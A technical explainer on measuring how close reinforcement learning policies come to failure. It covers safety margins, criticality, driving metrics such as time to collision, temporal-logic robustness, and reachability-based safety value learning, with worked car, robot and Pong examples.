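# Safety margins and criticality measures for reinforcement learning policies

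## What it means for a policy to be close to failure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Engineers use it to train agents that control robots and vehicles or play games, and they mostly judge these agents by their average score. A safety margin measures how much room remains before the agent fails, which the average does not show. It can be expressed in metres, seconds, probability or number of mistakes. Criticality, a related quantity, measures how much the outcome depends on the agent's action at a given moment.

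### The basic quantities

At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a numerical reward $r_t$. In CartPole, a standard test problem, the state is the position and speed of a cart and the angle and angular speed of a pole balancing on it. The agent pushes the cart left or right at each step and earns one point per step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. The policy $\pi$, usually a neural network, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. A rollout is one run of a policy from a given state.

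The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onward, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much each step of delay reduces a reward's weight in the return. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, used $\gamma = 0.99$ for agents that play Atari games. At that setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value and one 459 steps away for about 1%, so a disaster far enough ahead barely affects the return.

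Two averages of the return do most of the work in this field:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s] \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

$V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows its policy throughout. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes any action $a$ and then follows the policy. The difference $V^\pi(s) - Q^\pi(s,a)$ is therefore how much expected return the agent loses by departing from the policy once to take $a$.

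None of this defines failure, so the designer has to. The failure set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the states that the designer declares unacceptable, such as a collision or a fall. A margin function $g(s)$ assigns a number to every state, negative inside the failure set and larger the further the state is from it. If a lean of more than 12 degrees counts as a fall, $12 - |\text{angle}|$ is a workable margin for the pole, and a pole that leans 3 degrees has a margin of 9 degrees. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same sign convention, with $g(s) \ge 0$ meaning safe. Many control theorists use the opposite convention. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) treats positive values as violations, so a reader who compares papers has to check the sign first.

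### Why a high average return is not enough

A high return does not guarantee that a policy can be proved safe, even in CartPole, where return should track safety because a policy earns points only until it fails. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) selected six decision-tree policies that scored at least 490 out of 500 over 30 episodes. They then tried to prove that each would stay safe for 200 steps by computing forward from the whole range of starting states at once. The proof failed for all six, and for one it covered only 27 steps.

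A failed proof does not show that a policy fails, because the method overestimates the set of states the policy can reach. But for two of the policies, König and colleagues also found episodes that ended in failure before step 200. One of these policies failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A tester who ran 1,000 episodes of that policy would have had roughly one chance in 8,000 of seeing it fail.

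Sometimes the score does not reflect failure at all. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) studies a simulated robot arm that must reach a goal among pillars, where a collision does not end the episode. The arm can pass straight through a pillar to its goal, so the success rate stays near 100% even for a policy that collides in 80% of episodes. The paper instead reports the rate of success without collision, which is a better measure but still does not distinguish a clearance of a millimetre from one of half a metre.

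Policies that have not failed in any recorded run can still differ in how close they came to failing. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) compares CartPole policies at equal return. It groups results saved every 100 training episodes by return, then averages the largest pole angle within each group. At the maximum return of 500, the methods still differed in how far the pole had leaned, and the paper's own method had the smallest lean. The difference matters because an episode fails when the pole leans past 12 degrees, so a policy that lets it reach 11 degrees in normal conditions has only one degree left to absorb a worn motor or a bad sensor reading. Pole angle is a partial measure of closeness to failure, since the cart can also run off its track, but it is enough to separate policies with the same return.

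### Four different questions

Someone who describes a policy as close to failure may have any of four questions in mind:

- How far away is failure? The margin function gives the answer for the present state.
- Can it still be avoided? The usual measure is the safety value function, the lowest margin that lies ahead under the best available policy.
- How likely is it under this policy? The answer is a probability over the rollouts that this particular policy would produce.
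- How much would a wrong action cost? This is criticality, usually in units of lost reward.

The answers can disagree sharply. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second. It cannot steer but can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs $20^2 / (2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop. An early-braking policy brakes whenever the wall is within 50 metres, while a late-braking policy waits until the wall is within 35. The example has no randomness, so every probability is 0 or 1. In each row, the car is still at full speed.

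| Distance to wall | Crash avoidable? | Crash probability, early-braking policy | Crash probability, late-braking policy | Rise in the early-braking policy's crash probability after half a second of coasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 45 m | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 m | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The distance is positive in every row, including the last, where the crash is certain. The crash becomes unavoidable somewhere between 45 and 30 metres, but the distance alone doesn't show where. The last column is zero when the car is perfectly safe, jumps to one when the car has 5 metres to spare, and drops back to zero once the crash is unavoidable.

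Nearness and criticality can also differ in practice. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied robot policies that learn by copying demonstrations, and plotted several measures along one demonstration of a robot picking up a hammer. The paper's criticality score was highest just before the grasp, as the gripper lined up with the handle before touching it. A small error at that point prevents a stable grip, and the hammer falls. Once the gripper was well aligned, small errors in the grasp itself mattered less. A score based on distance to the hammer rose during the approach and then stayed flat, so it did not distinguish the later phases. This evidence comes from reading a graph of a single demonstration, but the mechanism is plausible.

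### Danger and criticality

Grushin and colleagues explain criticality with Pong, the video game in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. When the ball is far away, it may not matter whether the paddle goes up or down, since there is time to correct any mistake. When the ball is about to arrive, one wrong move can lose the point.

In another case, the ball has not yet crossed the line but is already out of the paddle's reach, so no move can save the point. *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise argues that in training, an agent needs data from several steps before the loss, because by the final step it is too late to prevent it.

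$Q$ values express the difference exactly. The paddle can move up, move down or stay. The $Q$ value of each move is the score for the current exchange if play is correct afterwards, with 0 for keeping the ball in play and −1 for losing the point.

- Ball far away: $Q$ is 0, 0, 0.
- Ball at the paddle, with one correct move: $Q$ is 0, −1, −1.
- Ball out of reach: $Q$ is −1, −1, −1.

The gap in $Q$ between the best and worst action is 0 when the ball is at the far end of the court, 1 at the next stage, and 0 again once the ball has passed the paddle. A criticality measure based on this gap therefore gives the first and last states the same value, even though $Q$ is 0 in the first and −1 in the last.

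*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) describes the same situation with patients instead of balls. A patient's state is a dead-end exactly when every available treatment has a value of −1, the value of certain death. Such a state is maximally dangerous but has zero criticality, because no choice of treatment changes the outcome. An alarm based only on criticality would stay off for that patient, so it has to go off earlier, while the treatments still differ in value.

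How critical a state is also depends on which mistakes one considers. Spielberg and Azaria (2018) point out in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* that even a car on a straight, empty road, which seems to be in a non-critical state, could hit a wall if the wheel turned suddenly. If every possible action counts, almost any moment on the road is critical and the measure stops being useful. They suggest giving more weight to plausible actions, perhaps based on the agent's current behavior. Ciftci and colleagues restrict the error to a small deviation from the demonstrated action.

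Whether a state counts as close to failure also depends on how much time is allowed for the damage to appear. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) calls a state safety-critical if at least one available action could lead to an unsafe state on the next step. This definition suits Frozen Lake, a grid game where a single step can end in a hole in the ice. It would miss the car at 45 metres if only a collision counted as unsafe, because half a second of coasting there makes a collision inevitable, but the collision happens after that half-second.

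### What the best controller could do and what this one will do

Whether the car at 45 metres is in danger depends on the policy driving it. The state and the car's physics make a crash avoidable from there whichever policy is installed, but the late-braking policy will still crash. Much confusion in this subject comes from failing to separate what is possible from a state from what a particular policy will do there.

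Three sets of states keep them apart. The largest is the set of states that are acceptable now, where $g(s) \ge 0$. Inside it lies what *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* calls the viability kernel, $\Omega$: the states from which some policy can stay out of the failure set for all time, whatever disturbances arise. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) adds a feasible set for each policy, $\mathcal{X}_\pi$, the states from which that policy will in fact remain safe. In a system without randomness or disturbances,

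$$\mathcal{X}_\pi \subseteq \Omega \subseteq \{s : g(s) \ge 0\}$$

The left-hand inclusion holds because a policy that stays safe from a state proves that staying safe from that state is possible. The reverse inclusion need not hold, because a policy can fail from a state where a better policy would stay safe. At 30 metres the car is in the largest set only. At 45 metres it is in the viability kernel but outside the feasible set of the late-braking policy, so a takeover is both needed and able to help. Identifying such states requires knowing both whether the current policy will fail and whether another policy could stay safe.

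*Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) defines two kinds of dead-end for tasks with a goal. A state is a dead-end for a given policy if that policy has no chance of reaching the goal from it, and a dead-end outright if no policy does.

Confusing the two leads to errors in both directions. If a property of the state is mistaken for a property of the policy, the late-braking car at 45 metres is classed as safe because a better driver could stop it. This is a false-safe error, in which a dangerous situation is classed as safe. Mistaking a property of the policy for one of the state produces false alarms. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) criticises an earlier method for this. The method judged states by the failures expected under the policy then being trained on the task, so it could label a safe state a dead-end merely because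 the agent had explored it too little to know how to get out.

Criticality has the same ambiguity. Grushin and colleagues measure it relative to the agent's own policy, as the reward the agent loses when random actions temporarily replace its choices. If the policy is already heading for failure, random actions reduce the reward only slightly and may even increase it, so measured criticality is low when a better decision would help most. They considered measuring criticality relative to an optimal policy, which would make it depend only on the state, but rejected this as impractical because finding a near-optimal policy can be intractable.

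### Who uses these measures

An engineer who wants to know why an agent lost a game, or why a shipment arrived 20 hours late, may have to search a record of thousands or even millions of steps. Grushin and colleagues propose using criticality to find the few decisions that mattered most. Because the record is complete, the engineer has time for slow calculations and repeated simulation.

Operators who watch several drones or self-driving trucks need to know how close a policy is to failure while there is still time to act. Grushin and colleagues expected this to let one team divide its attention among the vehicles, looking at one only when a wrong action would have serious consequences. They left a study with human operators to future work.

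Testers deciding on a release mostly want to know how likely the policy as it stands is to fail across all the conditions it may meet, and how narrowly it succeeded in the runs it passed. König and colleagues expect that safety-critical applications will come to require a proof of safety before deployment. Their proofs cover small decision-tree policies on two textbook control problems with known dynamics, and on CartPole the verifier mostly ran out of memory before reaching 200 steps. For larger systems, testers will usually have to work with estimates.

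## Defining failure and measuring the distance to it

Measuring how close a policy comes to failure takes four steps:

1. Write down the failure set as tests that a program can run on any state.
2. Choose a margin function $g(s)$ and state its unit.
3. Run the policy many times and record the lowest margin in each rollout.
4. Report how those minima are spread, as well as how many rollouts failed.

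Most of the difficulty is in measuring the distance to failure. Traffic researchers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, so many of the best-studied safety margins are for driving.

### Writing down the failure set

A failure test can consist of a few thresholds. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated walking robots while trying to limit falls. The four-legged Go1, one of these robots, counts as fallen when its base height is outside 0.22 to 0.65 metres or when it rolls or pitches by more than 60 degrees. Running out of time in an episode does not count as a fall.

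The failure count depends on how researchers choose these limits. The standard version of HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, has no failure test, so running on its back does not count as a fall. Daneshmand and colleagues added limits on height and pitch to HalfCheetah. For Ant, another simulated robot, they raised the lower height limit from 0.2 to 0.3 metres, which ends an episode sooner when the robot collapses. Fall counts for Ant from two papers may therefore cover different events.

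If the failure set omits a harm, every number computed from it will be too optimistic. One example is the robot arm that passed through pillars on its way to the goal. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe another in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, from a driving-simulation contest where a policy that stays still brings the collision rate to zero without being safe. More runs don't fix this error, because the program doesn't test for the missing harm. Someone has to go through the ways the system could hurt people or break things and check that each has a test.

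Some harms are hard to express as a limit on height or distance. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) instead uses a learned classifier to recognise failures. This widens the range of harms a robot can guard against, but the safeguard works only for outcomes that the robot's learned model of the world can predict. The classifier can also make mistakes, whereas a check against a height limit is wrong only if the sensor is faulty.

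### A braking car

Take the car heading for a wall again, this time with stronger brakes that can slow it by up to $a = 8$ metres per second squared. At speed $v$ it needs $v^2/(2a)$ metres to stop, so at distance $d$ from the wall its spare distance is

$$d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car 30 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of 5 metres. Here are three states of the same car under several possible margins. Time to collision is the distance divided by the speed, and required braking is $v^2/(2d)$, the constant deceleration that would stop the car exactly at the wall.

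| State | Time to collision | Required braking | Spare distance | Steps of coasting it can afford (0.1 s each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m, 20 m/s | 1.5 s | 6.7 m/s² | 5 m | 2 |
| 15 m, 10 m/s | 1.5 s | 3.3 m/s² | 8.75 m | 8 |
| 30 m, 25 m/s | 1.2 s | 10.4 m/s² | −9.1 m | none, a crash is unavoidable |

Clearance alone ranks the first and third states as equal, although the car can stop in one and not in the other. Time to collision ranks the first two as equal, although the slower car has much more room to spare. Required braking and spare distance order all three correctly because both account for stopping distance growing with the square of speed.

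The last column follows from the spare distance. At 20 metres per second, each step of coasting uses up 2 metres. After two steps the car still has 1 metre to spare, and after a third it is 1 metre short. The count in this column is an informal version of the number of mistakes a policy can make and still avoid failure.

All of this assumes a controller that brakes as hard as the car can. A policy that brakes at only 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from the first state, so it hits the wall at 10 metres per second. Its spare distance is −10 metres, compared with +5 metres for the best controller. An engineer who reports a spare distance should therefore say which braking rate they used. The safety value is calculated with the car's best braking, but predicting whether this policy will crash requires the policy's own braking rate.

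### What the driving measures assume

*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) reviews 43 measures of this kind. In automated driving research, "criticality" means the danger if a traffic situation continues, not how much the next action matters.

The best known is time to collision, which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces to work by Hayward in 1972. For two road users with predicted positions $p_1$ and $p_2$, it is

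$$\text{TTC}(t) = \min\{\tau \ge 0 : p_1(t+\tau) = p_2(t+\tau)\}$$

and infinite if the predicted positions never coincide. The prediction usually assumes that both keep their present velocity. That works well when one car follows another.

A time to collision means little without a threshold, and the right threshold depends on speed. The car can stop only if $d \ge v^2/(2a)$. Dividing both sides by $v$ gives

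$$\text{TTC} \ge \frac{v}{2a}$$

With brakes of 8 metres per second squared, the minimum is about 0.6 seconds at 10 metres per second and 1.6 seconds at 25. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark of simulated driving scenarios, uses fixed thresholds, classing times below 0.5 seconds as unsafe and those below 1.0 as near misses. The third car in the table, at 1.2 seconds, would count as safe even though braking could no longer prevent a collision. For this car, a threshold of 1.0 seconds is too low at any speed above 16 metres per second.

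Luo and colleagues make the required time increase with speed. Their formula sums a reaction time, the closing speed divided by the available deceleration, and an allowance for uncertainty. A learned model can then halve or double the result to suit the context. The formula is quite cautious, because for the car at 20 metres per second the second term alone is 2.5 seconds, twice the bare minimum of 1.25.

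A worse problem arises at junctions. Suppose two cars approach a crossing at right angles, each at 10 metres per second, one 20 metres away and the other 25. If the program treats each car as a point, the points reach the crossing half a second apart and never meet, so time to collision is infinite. But if each car is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, their bodies overlap 2.25 seconds from now. A program that represents the cars as rectangles would detect this collision, but it would still return infinity if the cars missed each other by a few centimetres.

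The distance of closest encounter, the smallest distance between the predicted positions, avoids the infinity. For these two cars it is about 3.5 metres between centres. But it does not include speeds, and Westhofen and colleagues rejected it for a left-turn test because it took too little account of the turning car's motion.

The jump to infinity also makes a series of measurements unstable. Westhofen and colleagues describe a car whose heading changes slightly between two moments, so that a collision is no longer predicted. The danger has hardly changed, but the measured time to collision jumps from a small number to infinity. For the left-turn test, they discarded every measure that depends on a predicted collision, at least with simple models of motion. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), drawing on later work in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, similarly found no universally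 valid measure. Ordinary time to collision suits cars in line, and a two-dimensional version extends it to crossing paths.

For crossings, Salah and colleagues also discuss post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a shared patch of road and another entering it. Analysts measure it from what happened, without any prediction, so it is suitable for scoring recorded rollouts, but it is available too late to trigger braking.

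The natural threshold for required braking is the braking the car has available. Westhofen and colleagues call the ratio of required to available braking the brake threat number, and a value of 1 or more means that braking cannot prevent the crash. It is 0.83 in the first state of the table and 1.3 in the third. Available braking is hard to know because it depends on tyres and road surface, so the crash potential index treats it as random. If it follows a normal distribution with mean 8 and standard deviation 1, the car in the first state has a 9% chance of lacking the 6.7 it needs, while the chance of insufficient braking in the second is practically zero.

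Sensor errors also affect time to collision, particularly when the closing speed is small. At a gap of 10 metres and a closing speed of 1 metre per second, time to collision is 10 seconds, but an error of up to half a metre per second in the speed can put the estimate anywhere between 6.7 and 20 seconds. *HERMES* (2026), which predicts conflicts at junctions, cites a finding that automatically extracted post-encroachment times were generally more robust than times to collision, though both were less reliable than values computed from ground-truth trajectories. A simulator provides exact positions, so a margin that works well there may be too noisy on the road.

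The review's advice on which measure suits which situation has limited support. Westhofen and colleagues say they relied on expert judgement for many entries because they found no evidence, and they call for quantitative studies. The ratings of validity are mostly informed opinion, though the formulas and the cases where they fail can be checked by arithmetic.

### Requirements with deadlines

Engineers can use signal temporal logic to write requirements that a distance cannot express, such as "stop within four seconds and never come closer than two metres". This formal language combines comparisons such as $d \ge 2$ with "and", "not" and operators for time. Each formula has a robustness score $\rho$, which *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes as roughly how much a trajectory could change before it switched between satisfying and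 violating the formula. The score is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it.

The score comes from a few rules, which *Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2021) sets out in recursive form:

- For a comparison $f(s) \ge c$, the score is $f(s) - c$.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores.
- "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" the maximum. Both follow from the rule for the more general operator "until".

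For the car, the requirement is

$$\varphi = \text{always}_{[0,4]}(d \ge 2) \ \wedge\ \text{eventually}_{[0,4]}(v \le 1)$$

with distance in metres, speed in metres per second and time in seconds. If the car brakes fully from 30 metres at 20 metres per second, it stops after 2.5 seconds, 5 metres from the wall. The first part scores $5 - 2 = 3$ and the second $1 - 0 = 1$, so $\rho = \min(3, 1) = 1$. If it coasts for two steps before braking, it stops 1 metre from the wall. The first part then scores −1, and so does the whole formula, although the car never touched anything.

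The lowest margin in a rollout is the simplest such score. For the formula "always $g(s) \ge 0$", robustness is $\min_t g(s_t)$, which is the value that the third step of the procedure records.

A minimum depends on a single moment, so improvement at any other moment does not raise it. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares several alternative scores that replace the standard minimum and maximum or score the basic comparisons differently. Anyone who reports a robustness score should therefore say which version they used.

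Robustness can also be a length of time. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures how long a trajectory could be delayed and still satisfy the formula. The braking car slows to 1 metre per second after about 2.4 seconds, so its speed curve could shift 1.6 seconds later and still meet the four-second deadline. But shifting the recorded curve does not account for the distance the car would travel before braking. A car that coasted at 20 metres per second for 1.6 seconds would have covered 32 metres and hit the wall. Finding out how much delay a policy can tolerate therefore requires simulating the delay.

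### Margins that mix units

The robustness score in the car example depends on the choice of units, because it is the smaller of a speed margin of 1 metre per second and a clearance margin of 3. If speed is measured in kilometres per hour, the speed margin becomes 3.6 and the score triples to 3. The clearance now seems closer to failing than the speed limit, although the car did nothing different.

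Daneshmand and colleagues point out this problem in their own work. They measure how far each robot is from standing upright, and a recovery controller takes over when that distance exceeds a set radius. For Go1 the distance is

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(z - 0.3)^2 + \text{roll}^2 + \text{pitch}^2}$$

where the height $z$ is in metres and the angles are in radians. They warn that the radii are not comparable between robots, because each distance mixes metres and radians.

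The distances can mislead for a single robot too. If Go1 sinks to 0.22 metres while level, it has fallen, but $D$ is only 0.08. If it tilts by 15 degrees at its normal height, $D$ is 0.26, although the robot is far from the 60-degree limit. The radius grows during training to at least 0.15. By then, the harmless tilt triggers the takeover, but a level robot can sink until it falls without triggering it. For Ant, by contrast, Daneshmand and colleagues acknowledge that their scaling gives orientation very little weight. By the published formula, turning the robot upside down at its normal height adds only 0.027 to the distance, as much as a height error of 2.7 centimetres.

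The method still reduced falls while training Go1, from about 17,500 with a standard algorithm to 830, not counting falls from training the recovery controller. A rough distance can be good enough for deciding when to intervene, but it would be a poor safety margin to report.

A better margin divides the room left in each direction by the room available in the normal pose, then takes the smallest:

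$$g(s) = \min\left(\frac{z - 0.22}{0.08},\ \frac{0.65 - z}{0.35},\ \frac{60 - |\text{roll}|}{60},\ \frac{60 - |\text{pitch}|}{60}\right)$$

with the angles now in degrees. The level robot that has sunk to 0.22 metres scores 0, and the one that tilts by 15 degrees scores 0.75. Changing units no longer changes the result. There is still a judgement inside it, since the formula treats losing half the height allowance as exactly as serious as losing half the tilt allowance. It's worth reporting the separate margins in metres and degrees as well.

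### Recording and reporting the minima

Suppose two policies each drive the car towards the wall, starting 30 metres away at 20 metres per second. One brakes at once and stops 5 metres from the wall. The other coasts for two steps and stops 1 metre from it. Neither crashes, so their failure counts are equal. If a damp road reduces the available braking from 8 to 7 metres per second squared, the stopping distance rises to 28.6 metres. The first policy still stops with 1.4 metres left, but the second crashes because it starts braking only 26 metres from the wall.

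A yes-or-no collision cost cannot distinguish these policies before the road gets wet. Daneshmand and colleagues used such a cost for two of their comparison methods, assigning 1 to each fall and 0 otherwise. It is simple and hard to misread, but it doesn't measure clearance. A more detailed score can also lose information when a failure occurs. Luo and colleagues note that the driving benchmark nuPlan combines progress, comfort and minimum time to collision, but sets the score to zero after any at-fault collision. A gentle bump and a high-speed crash therefore get the same score.

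Averaging minimum distances across runs can hide the most dangerous runs. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tests a mechanism that replaces a simulated driving agent's risky actions. Across four tasks, the mechanism cut the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007. But the reported minimum distance also fell in every task, including from 25.4 to 19.8 in merging traffic. Judged by distance alone, the mechanism would seem to have made driving more dangerous.

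Tomashevskiy explains that the mechanism permits close driving when the action is still acceptable. The average minimum clearance is also a poor guide to the worst runs. Four runs with minimum clearances of 0, 20, 20 and 20 metres average 15 metres despite including a crash, while four crash-free runs at 5 metres average only 5. It is better to report the lowest value, the 1st and 5th percentiles and the median, or to plot the whole distribution.

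The minimum also leaves out how long the danger lasted. Westhofen and colleagues describe two measures that include duration, the total time spent below a threshold and the shortfall summed over that time. With a threshold of 2 seconds, a car that spends 3 seconds at a time to collision of 1.5 seconds has a total shortfall of 1.5 seconds squared. A car that spends half a second at 1.0 has a lower minimum but a total shortfall of only 0.5. Westhofen and colleagues say no general rule yet exists for choosing between such summaries, so evaluations should report the duration as well as the minimum.

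Policies being compared should also face the same starting states and the same traffic, because a minimum over ten nearby vehicles tends to be lower than a minimum over two, even if the driving is equally careful. The recording interval matters too, because a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres between samples taken 0.1 seconds apart, and its closest approach to a crossing vehicle may fall between them.

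Every rollout that ends in a crash has a minimum clearance of zero, however hard the impact, so the report should also give the impact speed. From the table's first state, the policy that brakes at 5 metres per second squared hits the wall at 10 metres per second, and one that never brakes hits it at 20.

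## Estimating whether failure can still be avoided

The lowest margin in a rollout shows how close one policy came to failing, but not whether a better policy would have kept a larger margin or whether any policy could have avoided failure. Both can be determined from the safety value, which is the highest minimum margin that any policy can achieve from a given state. If the safety value is negative, failure is already unavoidable.

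### The safety value

In a system without randomness, the safety value of a state $s$ is

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{t \ge 0} g(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

Nobody can try every policy over an endless future, but the definition breaks into single steps. The lowest margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the lowest margin after the next step. The agent can no longer change the present margin. It can only choose the action that leads to the next state $s'$ with the highest safety value, so

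$$V(s) = \min\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\}$$

Researchers call this the safety Bellman equation. It takes a minimum instead of adding up rewards as the ordinary Bellman equation does, because a wide clearance later does not make up for a collision now.

For the car with brakes of 8 metres per second squared, let $g$ be the distance to the wall, which becomes negative if the car would have to pass through the wall to stop. The safety value is the distance left after the car brakes fully to a stop, which is 5 metres when the car starts 30 metres away at 20 metres per second. If the car brakes fully for the next 0.1 seconds, the safety value stays at 5. If it coasts instead, it is 28 metres away at the same speed and the value falls to 3. Each action therefore has its own safety value, which researchers write as $Q(s,a)$. Both values are positive here, so the car can still stop in time after either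 action.

The safety value of a particular policy, $V^\pi(s)$, replaces the maximum over actions with the action that policy would take. For the policy that brakes at only 5 metres per second squared, this value is −10 metres in the same state. Papers use "safety value" for both, so readers have to check which one a paper's method learns.

### States that no policy can save

Control theorists study the same problem in continuous time, under the name Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe it as a game in which the controller maximizes a score and a disturbance, such as wind, minimizes it. The disturbance can depend on what the controller has done so far, but not on its future choices. If the game's value is positive, the controller can succeed whatever the disturbance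 does, while a negative value means that some strategy of the disturbance forces a failure.

For systems whose state changes at rate $f(s,a,d)$ under action $a$ and disturbance $d$, the survey by Ganai and colleagues gives the equation that the value must satisfy. With positive values meaning safe, it becomes

$$0 = \min\left\{g(s) - V,\ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_a \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(s,a,d)\right\}$$

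At least one of the two terms must be zero. Either the worst moment is now and $V$ equals the present margin, or the worst moment is still to come and $V$ stays constant while both sides play optimally. The braking car satisfies the equation because, under full braking, its remaining distance and its stopping distance both shrink at rate $v$, so the spare distance does not change.

The states with negative value make up the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which every policy leads to failure. It contains the failure set and every other state outside the viability kernel. At a distance of 30 metres and a speed of 25 metres per second, the car is in the tube even though it has not hit anything yet.

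The size of this set depends on what the controller can observe before it acts. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the tube as the states from which some disturbance defeats every control signal, and describes its complement as the states from which one control signal works against every disturbance. The actual complement is larger, because it also includes states where the controller needs different responses to different disturbances. For example, a goalkeeper who knows where the shot will go may be able to save it, even though no single dive saves every shot.

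The traditional way to solve the equation is to divide the state space into a grid and update every cell. With 50 points along each axis, the car's distance and speed need 2,500 cells. Six state variables need about 16 billion, and ten need about $10^{17}$. Ganai and colleagues say engineers have used the grid approach on systems with at most six dimensions. Their survey lists learned methods for systems with far more, including a 112-dimensional state built from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They caution that someone still has to verify that a learned solution is valid.

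### Why learning needs a discount

A learning algorithm starts from a guess at $V$ and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side of the equation. This works reliably when the update is a contraction, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor. Every starting guess then leads to the same answer.

The safety Bellman update is not a contraction, so its equation can have more than one solution. For a parked car that stays where it is with a margin of $g = 1$, the equation is $V = \min\{1, V\}$. The correct value is 1, but 0.3 and −5 also satisfy the equation. An algorithm that starts from −5 stays there and wrongly classifies the car as unable to avoid failure. A grid solver can avoid this by starting from $V = g$ and only lowering the values. A neural network's errors go in both directions, and nothing in the equation raises a value that is too low.

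Fisac and colleagues published the usual remedy in 2019. It mixes in the present margin at every step:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\}$$

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$, the episode ends at this step and the current margin is the final score. The parked car's equation now has only one solution, $V = 1$, and every update multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, reducing an error to a tenth of its size can take about 230 updates.

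Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, set out the version for training a safety critic, a network that estimates $Q(s,a)$:

1. Run the system and store each state, its margin, the action and the next state.
2. For each stored step, find the highest value that the network gives any action in the next state.
3. Compute the target $y = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\{g(s),\ \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\}$.
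4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and $y$.
5. Repeat, usually raising $\gamma$ towards 1 as training goes on.

Suppose the present margin is 4, and the network outputs values of −1, 2 and 0.5 for the three actions in the next state. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.2$. Without the discount, the target would be 2.

The maximum in the second step also introduces an optimistic error, because it tends to select actions the network has overrated. Suppose two actions both have a true value of −0.1, and the network's estimate for each is off by 0.3, independently and equally likely to be too high or too low. There is then a three in four chance that at least one action gets a value of +0.2, which makes the state look safe even though failure is unavoidable. The risk is greater when the training data are fixed in advance, as when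 Jiang and colleagues learn the safety value from recordings of a real vehicle driven at its limits. The network may then overrate a manoeuvre that no driver attempted, with no new data to correct the error.

### What the discount does to a doomed state

Even a perfectly trained network gives the wrong sign when failure is far enough away. Picture a corridor in which every state has a margin of +1 and the agent can only move forward, towards a final state with a margin of −2. Every state in the corridor is doomed, so the true safety value is −2 throughout. With the 2019 equation, the value $k$ steps before failure follows from the value one step closer:

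$$V_k = (1-\gamma) + \gamma V_{k-1}, \qquad V_0 = -2$$

Its solution is

$$V_k = 1 - 3\gamma^k$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, this value turns positive 11 steps before failure, so the network classifies states at least that far from failure as safe even when failure can no longer be avoided. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it turns positive 110 steps before failure, which gives a robot that makes 50 decisions a second 2.2 seconds of warning.

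The exact discounted value is never below the true one, because the equation averages the present margin with a term that is never larger. It can therefore produce false-safe errors but no false alarms. Designers can compensate with a threshold above zero, which they can set from held-out data using a statistical method called conformal calibration.

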